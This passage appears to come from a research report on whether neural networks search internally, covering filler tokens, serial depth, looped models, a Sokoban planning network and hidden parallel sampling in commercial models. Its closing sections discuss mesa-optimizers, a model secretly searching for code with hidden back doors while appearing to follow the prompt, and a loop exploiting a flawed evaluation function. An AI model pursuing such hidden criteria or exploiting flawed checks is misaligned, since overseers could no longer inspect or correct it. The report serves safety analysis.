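Extra width can still be very useful, including for search. Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of number pairs and must decide whether any three add up to (0, 0) when only the last digit of each sum counts. For the list (0, 1), (1, 0), (7, 3), (2, 7), the answer is yes, because the last three add up to (10, 10).

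A network can solve this by assigning each dot a different pair of items. At each dot, one layer adds the pair and the next checks whether a third item completes the sum. The network then computes at the final position whether there was a match at any dot. With 12 items there are 66 pairs, and the network can check them all simultaneously. A network that works this way is searching, since it forms alternatives and tests each against a criterion, but the visible text is a row of dots.

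The trained models solved the puzzle perfectly with filler dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. They learned to use the dots only when their training also included examples with the sums for all the combinations written out in a fixed order. They did not learn from examples in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, and that kind of reasoning can't be done in parallel across dots anyway.

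The difference between parallel sampling and sequential reasoning therefore has a counterpart inside the network. The model processes filler positions in parallel, like separate attempts, while each written token builds on the ones before it. Unlike separate attempts, however, a filler position can use partial results from earlier positions.

### What large models compute over filler

Pfau's small models learned their method from tailored examples. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two very large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no such training. In one task, the model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). In another, it must solve a chain of equations with made-up variable names. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 61%. Dots placed before the question did not help,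 presumably because the network had no question to process yet.

Brauer and colleagues read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which tokens score highest there. On the addition task, the first number appeared over the early dots and the second over later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

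The researchers then tested whether the model used the information they had read with the lens. They took two questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one run into the other. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Copying only the 12 positions where one of the numbers was readable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region.

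On the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler dots in the same layer order as they did without filler. When the model reasoned in writing, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The computation over filler therefore looks more like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like written reasoning done silently. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on a visual summary of a single task.

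It is unclear why extra width helps so much with a chain of equations. The chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers, so the difficulty may be in finding and keeping the right values, and more positions give more places to do that. These tasks have one correct intermediate result at every step and don't require comparing alternatives, so a network that never searches could make the same gains.

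### Measuring the depth available without text

A limit on consecutive steps also limits some kinds of search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose count for Gemma 3 appeared earlier, measure this limit with a quantity they call opaque serial depth. They break a computation into simple operations and mark the points whose content a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of operations between marked points.

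The steps can be counted in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps. The second takes four steps because it multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs (two steps), and sets negative results to zero. The output multiplies and adds four numbers in the same way, which takes three steps and brings the total to nine.

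Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. A network may also use far fewer steps than it has available. This was apparently true of the models that could not add more than about six numbers without writing out their work.

Sheffield and colleagues refined the definition later in 2026 by specifying which points count as readable. The model must have learned from human-understandable material to produce output there, the output must consist only of tokens whose meanings come from that material, and nobody may have modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect the count, even if it makes the text hard to follow. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, activations of width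 *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with 62 layers, a width of 5,376 and 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of about 5,300 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure is more than twice as large, at least partly because Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only 62 steps.

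No open-weights model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the maximum has grown slowly. Other designs could increase depth quickly. A looped model, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A model that replaced written reasoning with 1,000 steps of passing its activations back to its first layer would have 1,000 times the depth of one pass.

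The measure counts steps regardless of how much each one accomplishes. Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in their definition, because it comes from a long series of operations that each take very little compute.

If a search has to test one option before choosing the next, and each round takes four layers, a 62-layer network can fit about 15 rounds into a forward pass. It can test many more options if it tests them in parallel, as in 3SUM. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning actions in an uncertain world. They expect it to be hard for networks of limited depth to do much planning in one pass.

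### A looped model that changes its answer

Looped models ease this limit. They also reuse their weights, so a subroutine learned once can run many times. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, a repeatable block of four, and two layers at the end. When the block runs 30 times, the activations pass through 124 layers in sequence.

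Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so it can answer after any of them. Cui and Ye used this to record the probability of each answer after every repetition. They wrote 260 four-option questions and ran each one with the options in 25 different orders.

On a question about how starfish are classified, the probability was at first spread over the options, then moved to "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three repetitions and a different answer later led for at least three and was the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and the new answer was correct in 52% of them.

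The model usually abandoned a tempting wrong answer. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, in 22% the next closest, and in 6% the least close. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, but 33% would be more appropriate because the percentages cover only the three wrong options. Since they add up to 100%, they include no cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer. Either the model never did so or the count omits those cases, and omitting them would make reversals look more helpful than they are.

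Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal than in cases without one. If that is a relative increase, accuracy without a reversal was about 39%. They conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but this comparison can't establish that. The cases without a reversal include those where the model stuck with a wrong answer, and they may involve different questions. A better test would compare the model's answers to every question after, say, 10 and 30 repetitions, counting right answers lost as well as gained.

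The researchers varied the difficulty directly by changing the answer options. The probabilities took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the model remained uncertain through all 30 repetitions.

All of this evidence comes from one fairly small model answering multiple-choice questions. Cui and Ye say it is untested whether the pattern appears in larger looped models or when a model has to write its own answer.

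### Whether shifting probability is search

Cui and Ye call this process search. The model assigned different probabilities to the options and ended up favouring one, which resembles evaluation and selection. But it did not generate the options, because they were already in the question. The list experiment with GPT-4-turbo had the same limitation.

Shifting probabilities are also weak evidence that the model evaluates each option separately. A network that only added up evidence over its repetitions could change its leading answer and take longer to settle on hard questions. For example, a simple word association between "starfish" and "fish" might take effect early, and facts about biology might take effect later. An image classifier that wavered between "dog" and "wolf" would show the same patterns without searching.

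Evidence that rejecting one option causes the network to examine another would support the idea that it searches. Researchers could look for a separate score for each option in the activations, lower the leading option's score, and check whether the network then evaluates an alternative it had not yet assessed. Open-ended questions would also help, because any alternatives found in the activations would be ones the model had produced itself.

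### Plans and alternatives in ordinary language models

Rhyming couplets give some evidence about whether ordinary language models prepare future words before writing them. A model that follows a line ending in "fright" with one ending in "night" could choose the rhyme before it begins the second line, or look back at "fright" when it gets to the end. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

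Ma and Rui first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better there than at the words that followed. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt whose first line ended differently, for example in "fear", to see whether the second line would rhyme with the new word. In Gemma-3-27B, it did up to 63% of the time, depending on the layer. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. These models still relied on the last word of the first line, although information about the rhyme was also present at the line break.

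The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large. This contrast shows that a probe can find a plan-like pattern in a model that does not use it at that point. Gemma-3-27B does use the pattern, which shows that it selects a rhyme in advance, but the experiment does not show that it compares several rhymes first.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives more directly. They trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph. Every graph had two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. For graphs that a model solved, they compared how much its activations before the first step revealed about the correct path it did not take and about the decoy. They measured this by mutual information, which is how much knowing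 one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

In models given ordinary next-token training, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were four points long, and 1.45 times as much when they were six points long. On the six-point paths, models trained to predict several tokens ahead had a higher ratio (1.82) and higher accuracy (85% against 60%).

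So these models keep some information about a good alternative, at least on average over many graphs, but they may not have compared it with the path they chose. A network that marks every point connected to both the start and the goal would have information about both correct paths, and could follow either one without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter the information about the unused path to see whether the model's choice would change. Ma and Rui's results show why this test is needed, and researchers have done it most thoroughly in a much smaller network that plays Sokoban.

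## A Sokoban network whose insides were checked

Guez and colleagues inferred in 2019 that their Sokoban network planned, partly because it played better when given more time to compute. Other researchers later examined the activations and weights of networks with the same design and confirmed that these networks form plans and act on them. It was harder to establish whether they also search.

### The game, the network and the thinking steps

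In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and 64 squares.

For *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. They rewarded it for solving levels but didn't give it a search procedure or the rules for how boxes move. The network solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

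In a thinking step, the researchers replace the network's chosen move with one that does nothing. The network then runs again on the same position, with its memory carried over. Six thinking steps at the start of a level add 54 layers of sequential computation but no new information about the level.

With up to ten such steps, the success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured a gain of 4.7% for six steps, with a slight drop beyond 16. Guez and colleagues found no such gain in a simpler recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board. However, the simpler networks also played much worse, which could be why the extra steps didn't help them.

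Guez and colleagues took a "behaviourist approach" to planning, judging it by what the network did rather than how it worked inside. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to use extra time well, learn from little data and cope with unfamiliar situations, and their network did all three. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. They concluded that it had learned a strategy that it refines by repeating identical steps, which they called an essential property of a planning algorithm.

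### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design and looked inside it. They used a more demanding definition of planning, which required the network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its actions accordingly.

The researchers trained probes on the network's memory at each square to predict whether a box would leave that square later in the game, and in which direction. They scored the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real moves with few false alarms. Probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, so the network had computed the information itself.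 The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also changed in sensible ways. In one level, the first route would have pushed a box down a corridor and blocked the agent's way to another box. A few runs later, the arrows showed a longer route around the corridor. When two boxes had routes to the same target, the network often redirected one box to another target.

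To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the memory so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of the walking cases and 4% to 32% of the pushing cases.

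Another set of levels connects the network's plans to the gain from thinking steps. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks good but seals the corridor. The network solved none of 200 such levels without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority with enough thinking steps. It could also solve these levels without extra time if the researchers wrote into its memory that the agent would later walk through the corridor's mouth. During thinking steps, the probes showed the planned path growing back from the far end until it reached the mouth, and then the plan for the first box changed. So the extra time helps here by letting the network finish this part of the plan before it makes an irreversible push.

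The network needed more thinking steps when corridors were longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed none for corridors of two squares, one for six, two for ten and three for fourteen. Bush and colleagues count this as behavioural evidence of search, but it is weak. The network mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so any method that has to carry a signal down the corridor would take longer in a longer corridor, even if it never compared two routes.

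They also followed the network through early training, testing it after every million moves. The more accurately the probes decoded its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation would prove little without the interventions.

### A plan, but no sign of a search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which the earlier work had conflated. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network represents a plan causally if a simple probe can read the plan from its activations and changing those activations changes the plan accordingly. They define search as generating several whole or partial plans, predicting the outcome of each, and choosing the one that scores best. A network could therefore have a plan without having searched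 for it.

They trained another copy of the network and tested their probes on much harder levels. To change what a probe with weights *p* would read, they made the smallest change to the activations *h* that raised the probe's score to a chosen level *α*:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

The table shows how well each probe predicted the future (F1 score, out of 100) and how often changing its reading altered the agent's behaviour as intended.

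| What the probe predicts | F1 | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Changing the planned direction of a box worked about half the time. Many of the failures were attempts to send a box somewhere it would get stuck, which the network mostly did not do. The best-case column allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The other probes show that accurate prediction alone can be misleading. For example, the probe for the next box was right fairly often, but changing what it read rarely affected the agent.

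The plan also extended far ahead, with the box probe predicting more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. With more thinking steps, the plan became longer and more accurate, and the network made fewer hasty pushes. Some levels it solved only with six thinking steps, and without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

The network also creates extra thinking time during ordinary play. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the circling. The gain from added thinking steps therefore understates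 how much the network uses extra computation, because it already gets some by circling.

The researchers then looked for signs of search. They saw the network revise its plans, but never saw it hold two plans at once with a value for each. A probe could read the value of the whole position almost perfectly, but that value may only reflect how many squares the agent still has to cross. The number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The researchers concluded that the network probably does not search in their sense, but they had low confidence in this because it could be scoring plans in a way they did not test.

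### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same trained network at the level of individual weights. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels store planned movements and named them path channels. A high number in a "box right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Reading such a plan requires no probe. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

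To start a route, the network uses filters that detect boxes and targets and mark the adjacent squares with possible moves. Other filters then copy these marks outward one square at a time, so routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. This is a form of bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues had suspected from the growth of the arrows. The filters that extend a route straight have larger weights than those that turn it, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

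Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The filters that extend a route also spread these negative numbers back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route replace it. In one large level, a route growing back from the target came to a junction, continued straight, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back towards the junction and weakened that route. Another route, which turned at the junction, then grew and reached the box. When the researchers made the signal at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

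They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, in cases where part of a route had faded after a neighbouring square turned negative. Reversing the negative signal prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves far in the future and 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves. Imminent moves can also fade because they lose to a competing move.

At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest wins. The 2024 study had failed to find this competition. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, right then down or down then right, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

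So plans do compete, and the one with the stronger activation wins. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects and becomes strong first. This, rather than any measurement of length, is apparently why the network normally chooses short routes. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares from completion, the longer route won because its activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the shorter route won.

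The 2024 study may have missed the competition because it looked for a separate value for each plan, whereas in this network the numbers that represent a route also determine whether it wins. The study's probes were also trained on data that left out the first five moves of each level, when much of the competition takes place.

The explanation does not yet cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and filters, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

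### Is this search?

The network generates alternative routes, strengthens or weakens them according to obstacles and targets, and selects the strongest. This meets the report's definition of search, at least over routes for a single box.

It is less clear whether the network meets the definition given by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues. Their definition allows competing plans to be fragments of routes, but it requires the network to evaluate the plans' predicted outcomes. Activation strength reflects whether a route runs into a wall or reaches a target, but it also depends on how straight the route is and on built-in biases between directions. The network compares routes only where they conflict on a square, and it does not give each complete plan a score, as some people would expect search to do.

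The lack of a score for length doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, extends all routes at the same rate and takes the first to reach the goal. It finds the shortest route without comparing lengths.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs its own search. They treat the path activations as a learned value function and note that it differs from the training reward, which penalizes every move. This is a reasonable reading, but Hubinger and colleagues required an explicitly represented objective. The activations show the preference for connecting boxes to targets, but the preference for short routes exists only in how fast routes grow. Whether that is explicit enough depends on the definition, so more measurements of the network would not settle it.

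### How good the outward sign was

The gain from thinking steps correctly suggested that the network planned. The absence of a gain is a much less reliable sign that a network does not plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a network without memory. Their probe predicted its future box moves about as well as those of the recurrent network (an F1 of 84.5), and its plan formed from layer to layer within a single run. Thinking steps cannot help this network because it starts afresh on every move.

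On some larger boards, extra thinking steps stopped helping even the recurrent network. It solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however many steps it had. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced failures on large boards to the path activations, which weaken as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network's existing planning mechanism solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25.

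One network that plans and improves with extra steps also provides little evidence about how often networks that don't plan improve with them too. The likelihood ratio depends on that false-alarm rate as well as on how often planners show the gain. Researchers chose this network because it already behaved like a planner. To estimate the false-alarm rate, they would need to examine many networks that improve with extra steps, including some that nobody suspected of planning.

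### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban work shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planning procedure in a network that has no built-in planner. Researchers could apply the same sequence of tests to language models: read a possible plan from the activations, change it, see whether the behaviour changes to match, and find out how the network chose that plan over others. Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment got as far as changing the plan, but in most of their models the behaviour did not change to match.

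The gain from extra thinking steps is harder to interpret in a language model. In the Sokoban network, a thinking step adds computation but no text, so any improvement must come from inside the network. A language model that reasons for longer also writes down intermediate results and reads them back, which alone can raise its accuracy. Looped language models are a closer match. Parallel sampling has no counterpart in these experiments, because each thinking step continues from the memory left by the previous one.

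The Sokoban network was also unusually easy to interpret. Its memory has the same layout as the board, a box can move in only four directions, and the network has only 1.29 million parameters. A small language model with 2 billion parameters has about 1,500 times as many. Researchers could list every possible move in advance and look for each one at a known place in the network's memory. For a model writing a proof or a program, they would first have to work out what the alternatives are and where the model might represent them.

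The mechanism may not carry over either. The Sokoban network applies the same small filters at every square and reuses them on every run, which suits a method that extends routes one square at a time. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and can reuse them only by processing more tokens. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues caution that a transformer might learn a different algorithm, even for Sokoban.

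## When the sampling loop is hidden inside the system

People who pay for a stronger setting of a commercial language model often don't know whether the extra computation goes into a longer chain of thought, several parallel attempts or both. The researchers who gave the Sokoban network extra thinking steps knew what kind of computation they had added.

### What developers disclose

GPT-5.5 Pro is a clear example. In its system card, OpenAI (2026) describes Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that adds parallel test-time compute. The developer documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro*, describes it as using "more compute to think harder", which most readers would take to mean one longer chain. OpenAI says the pro mode of its successor, GPT-5.6, performs "more model work" and returns a single final answer, which could mean parallel sampling, longer reasoning or both.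 OpenAI also offers a pro option for its GPT-6 models.

Google says its Deep Think modes use parallel computation. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) attributes the mode's high scores to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. InfoQ (2025) reports that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reasoned for longer, revised and combined its parallel solutions, and had extra reinforcement learning to help it use them. A gain over the ordinary Gemini model could therefore come from more attempts, longer attempts or different weights.

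Other systems start copies of themselves. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces a setting called ultra, which coordinates four parallel agents by default. Ultra raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, from 90.4% with a single agent to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and from 88.8% to 91.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The announcement's text attributes the 92.2% to "GPT‑5.6 Sol", and only the results table shows that this score took four agents.

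Comparisons between models often mix settings in this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary thinking mode. The gap may reflect both a newer model and a different way of running it. Every score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is the highest at any effort setting, so two scores in the same column may come from different amounts of reasoning.

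Software can also change a score without any parallel sampling. Fortune (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 66% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI says its software changes two settings to match real use more closely.

### Separating the sources of a gain

McFadyen and colleagues, whose results on Humanity's Last Exam appeared earlier, measured several of these effects in a June 2026 study of up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five of the benchmarks. In five runs per task, a perfect checker told the model whether each answer was right, and in another five it did not. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, the researchers reused earlier runs.

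Each run in the main experiment could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The software summarised older text when a run grew too long, allowed up to 999 submissions, and ended the run if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tokens beyond the usual limit | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, with feedback | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
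|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |

The columns overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. A higher token limit, for example, also leaves room for more submissions. In the last column, the total number of tokens is held constant, so each of the ten attempts gets a tenth of them. That column reports coverage, with no step for selecting an answer. Every run used summaries of older text, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

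Even so, the gains from a higher token limit and from resubmitting differed between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token limit added almost nothing, while resubmitting added 13 to 16 points. On FrontierMath, a higher token limit helped more than resubmitting, although the test covered only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On the cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

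The value of parallel sampling also depended on the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath they needed 9 to 10 million tokens to do so, and an experiment with a smaller budget would have shown that splitting the tokens lowered the score. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. The newer models may search better within a long attempt, or they may carry out long procedures more reliably.

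The software's rules for stopping and scoring also affect the results. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A curve could therefore flatten because the model had run out of new answers, even if more computing could still help. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

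### How one curve can have several causes

Very different systems can produce the same plot of accuracy against total tokens. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark when it reasons for 10,000 tokens, and a perfect checker selects among its attempts. It succeeds 75% of the time with two attempts and 94% with four. A second model might reach 75% with a single attempt of 20,000 tokens and 94% with a single attempt of 40,000. A third might reach 75% with one attempt of 20,000 tokens and 94% when the checker selects between two attempts of that length.

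| Total tokens | Accuracy | More attempts | A longer attempt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 × 10,000 | 1 × 10,000 | 1 × 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 2 × 10,000 | 1 × 20,000 | 1 × 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 94% | 4 × 10,000 | 1 × 40,000 | 2 × 20,000 |

The gain in the "more attempts" column follows from the coverage formula and is not evidence of internal search, but the gain in the "longer attempt" column might be evidence of it. Anyone who sees only the first two columns cannot tell which kind of gain they are looking at.

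Response times are an unreliable clue to hidden parallel sampling. Parallel attempts use more tokens without taking much longer, but generation speed can also change for other reasons. OpenAI sells a faster mode for Astra that generates text at up to twice the usual speed, and other companies can change their hardware without telling users.

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation*, reviews studies of extra computing from the perspective of a team deciding how to spend its budget. Emadi finds three recurring problems: studies count success before anything has selected an answer, use information that a deployed system would not have, and leave out some costs. As an example of the second problem, a study may use the answer key to sort questions by difficulty before deciding how much computing each one gets. Emadi proposes that studies report the resources,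 information and procedure behind every score.

Readers who want to use a curve as evidence about the model itself need four facts:

- **Tokens per attempt**, because a total doesn't show whether any single chain became longer.
- **The number of attempts**, and whether later ones could see earlier ones.
- **The selection rule**, such as a vote, a test suite, a model acting as judge, or credit for any correct attempt.
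- **Feedback**, meaning anything the model or the loop learned about whether an answer was right before the final answer.

A company could publish all four without revealing its weights or prompts. OpenAI gives part of this information for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had the same chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%, so it must succeed often on some tasks and almost never on others.

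### Whether the location of the search matters

Some people would object that these distinctions don't matter for safety. A model, a loop and a verifier together form a system that searches, whatever happens inside the model. If that system finds a way to break into a hospital's network, the harm to the hospital is the same whether the model or a separate program compared the options.

This objection is right about what a system can do, so safety tests should cover the system people use, including its loop. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that parallel computing could change the risk. An outside loop can also cause harm even when no single attempt is directed at it. If the loop keeps whatever passes a flawed test, it will tend to find outputs that exploit the flaw.

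But the location of the search makes a large difference to what people can do about it. As with the audited code around the non-agentic predictor described earlier, they can read an outside criterion, replace it or switch it off. They can also limit the number of attempts, which limits how far selection can push the result. For *N* attempts drawn independently, and any kind of output *A*,

$$P(\text{the loop returns } A) \le N \times P(\text{one attempt produces } A),$$

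because the loop can return only something that one of the attempts contains. If a model writes code with a hidden back door once in a million attempts, a loop that draws 1,000 attempts will return such code at most once in 1,000 uses, even if its verifier prefers back doors. There is no comparable limit for a search inside the model, because an outsider doesn't know how many options it considered or what it preferred. Its effects are already part of the probability for a single attempt.

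### AlphaEvolve as an example

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns its scores. In each cycle, the outer software takes an earlier program from a database, shows it to a Gemini model along with other successful programs, and asks for changes. It then runs and scores the changed program and adds promising results to the database. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969 requires.

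Each of these attempts can build on earlier successes, so they are not parallel samples and the bound above doesn't apply to the whole process. Showing the model a selected program changes what it is likely to write next, so an output that was once extremely rare can become common after several rounds. The results were worse when Google DeepMind's researchers gave the model the original program every time, which suggests that the outer loop's benefit doesn't come only from making many attempts.

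Suppose an engineer uses such a system to speed up a sorting program, but the evaluation function measures only time and doesn't check that the list is sorted. The search will soon find a program that returns the list unchanged. Anyone who reads the function can see that the check is missing, and adding it redirects the search without retraining the model. If the engineer later cares more about memory than speed, they only need to replace the function. They can also use the stored programs and scores to find when the faulty solution first appeared.

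A learned criterion is much harder to inspect or change. For example, the Sokoban network's preference for short routes is not a number that someone could look up and edit.

However, a criterion outside the model is not always readable. If the evaluation function uses another language model to rate an essay, people can replace that judge but can't read its standards the way they can read code. Even when a company can read the criterion, users of its commercial product usually can't see how the product chooses among parallel answers. But OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* states that the software coordinating its agents' model calls is open source, so developers can inspect it.

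An outer criterion also controls only what it measures. If twenty programs would run equally fast, the model's own tendencies largely determine which one it proposes. A model that searched internally for programs with a hidden weakness could satisfy both the evaluation function and its own criterion. Replacing the function might not remove the weakness, and switching off the loop would not stop the model's internal search.

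People can redirect an internal search as easily as an external one by changing the prompt, if the model adopts the goal in the prompt as its criterion. But the concern about learned search is that a model might pursue something else while appearing to follow the prompt, so we can't assume that this condition holds.

Training can also carry the effects of an outer search into the model. A comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from early 2025, suggests that a major use of expensive reasoning models is to produce training data for their successors. Developers could take a session that eventually reached the right answer, remove the dead ends, and train the next model on the clean version. The next model might then reach such answers without repeating the search, through amortised rather than direct optimization, and switching off the original loop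 would not undo what it had learned.

### When the model runs the loop

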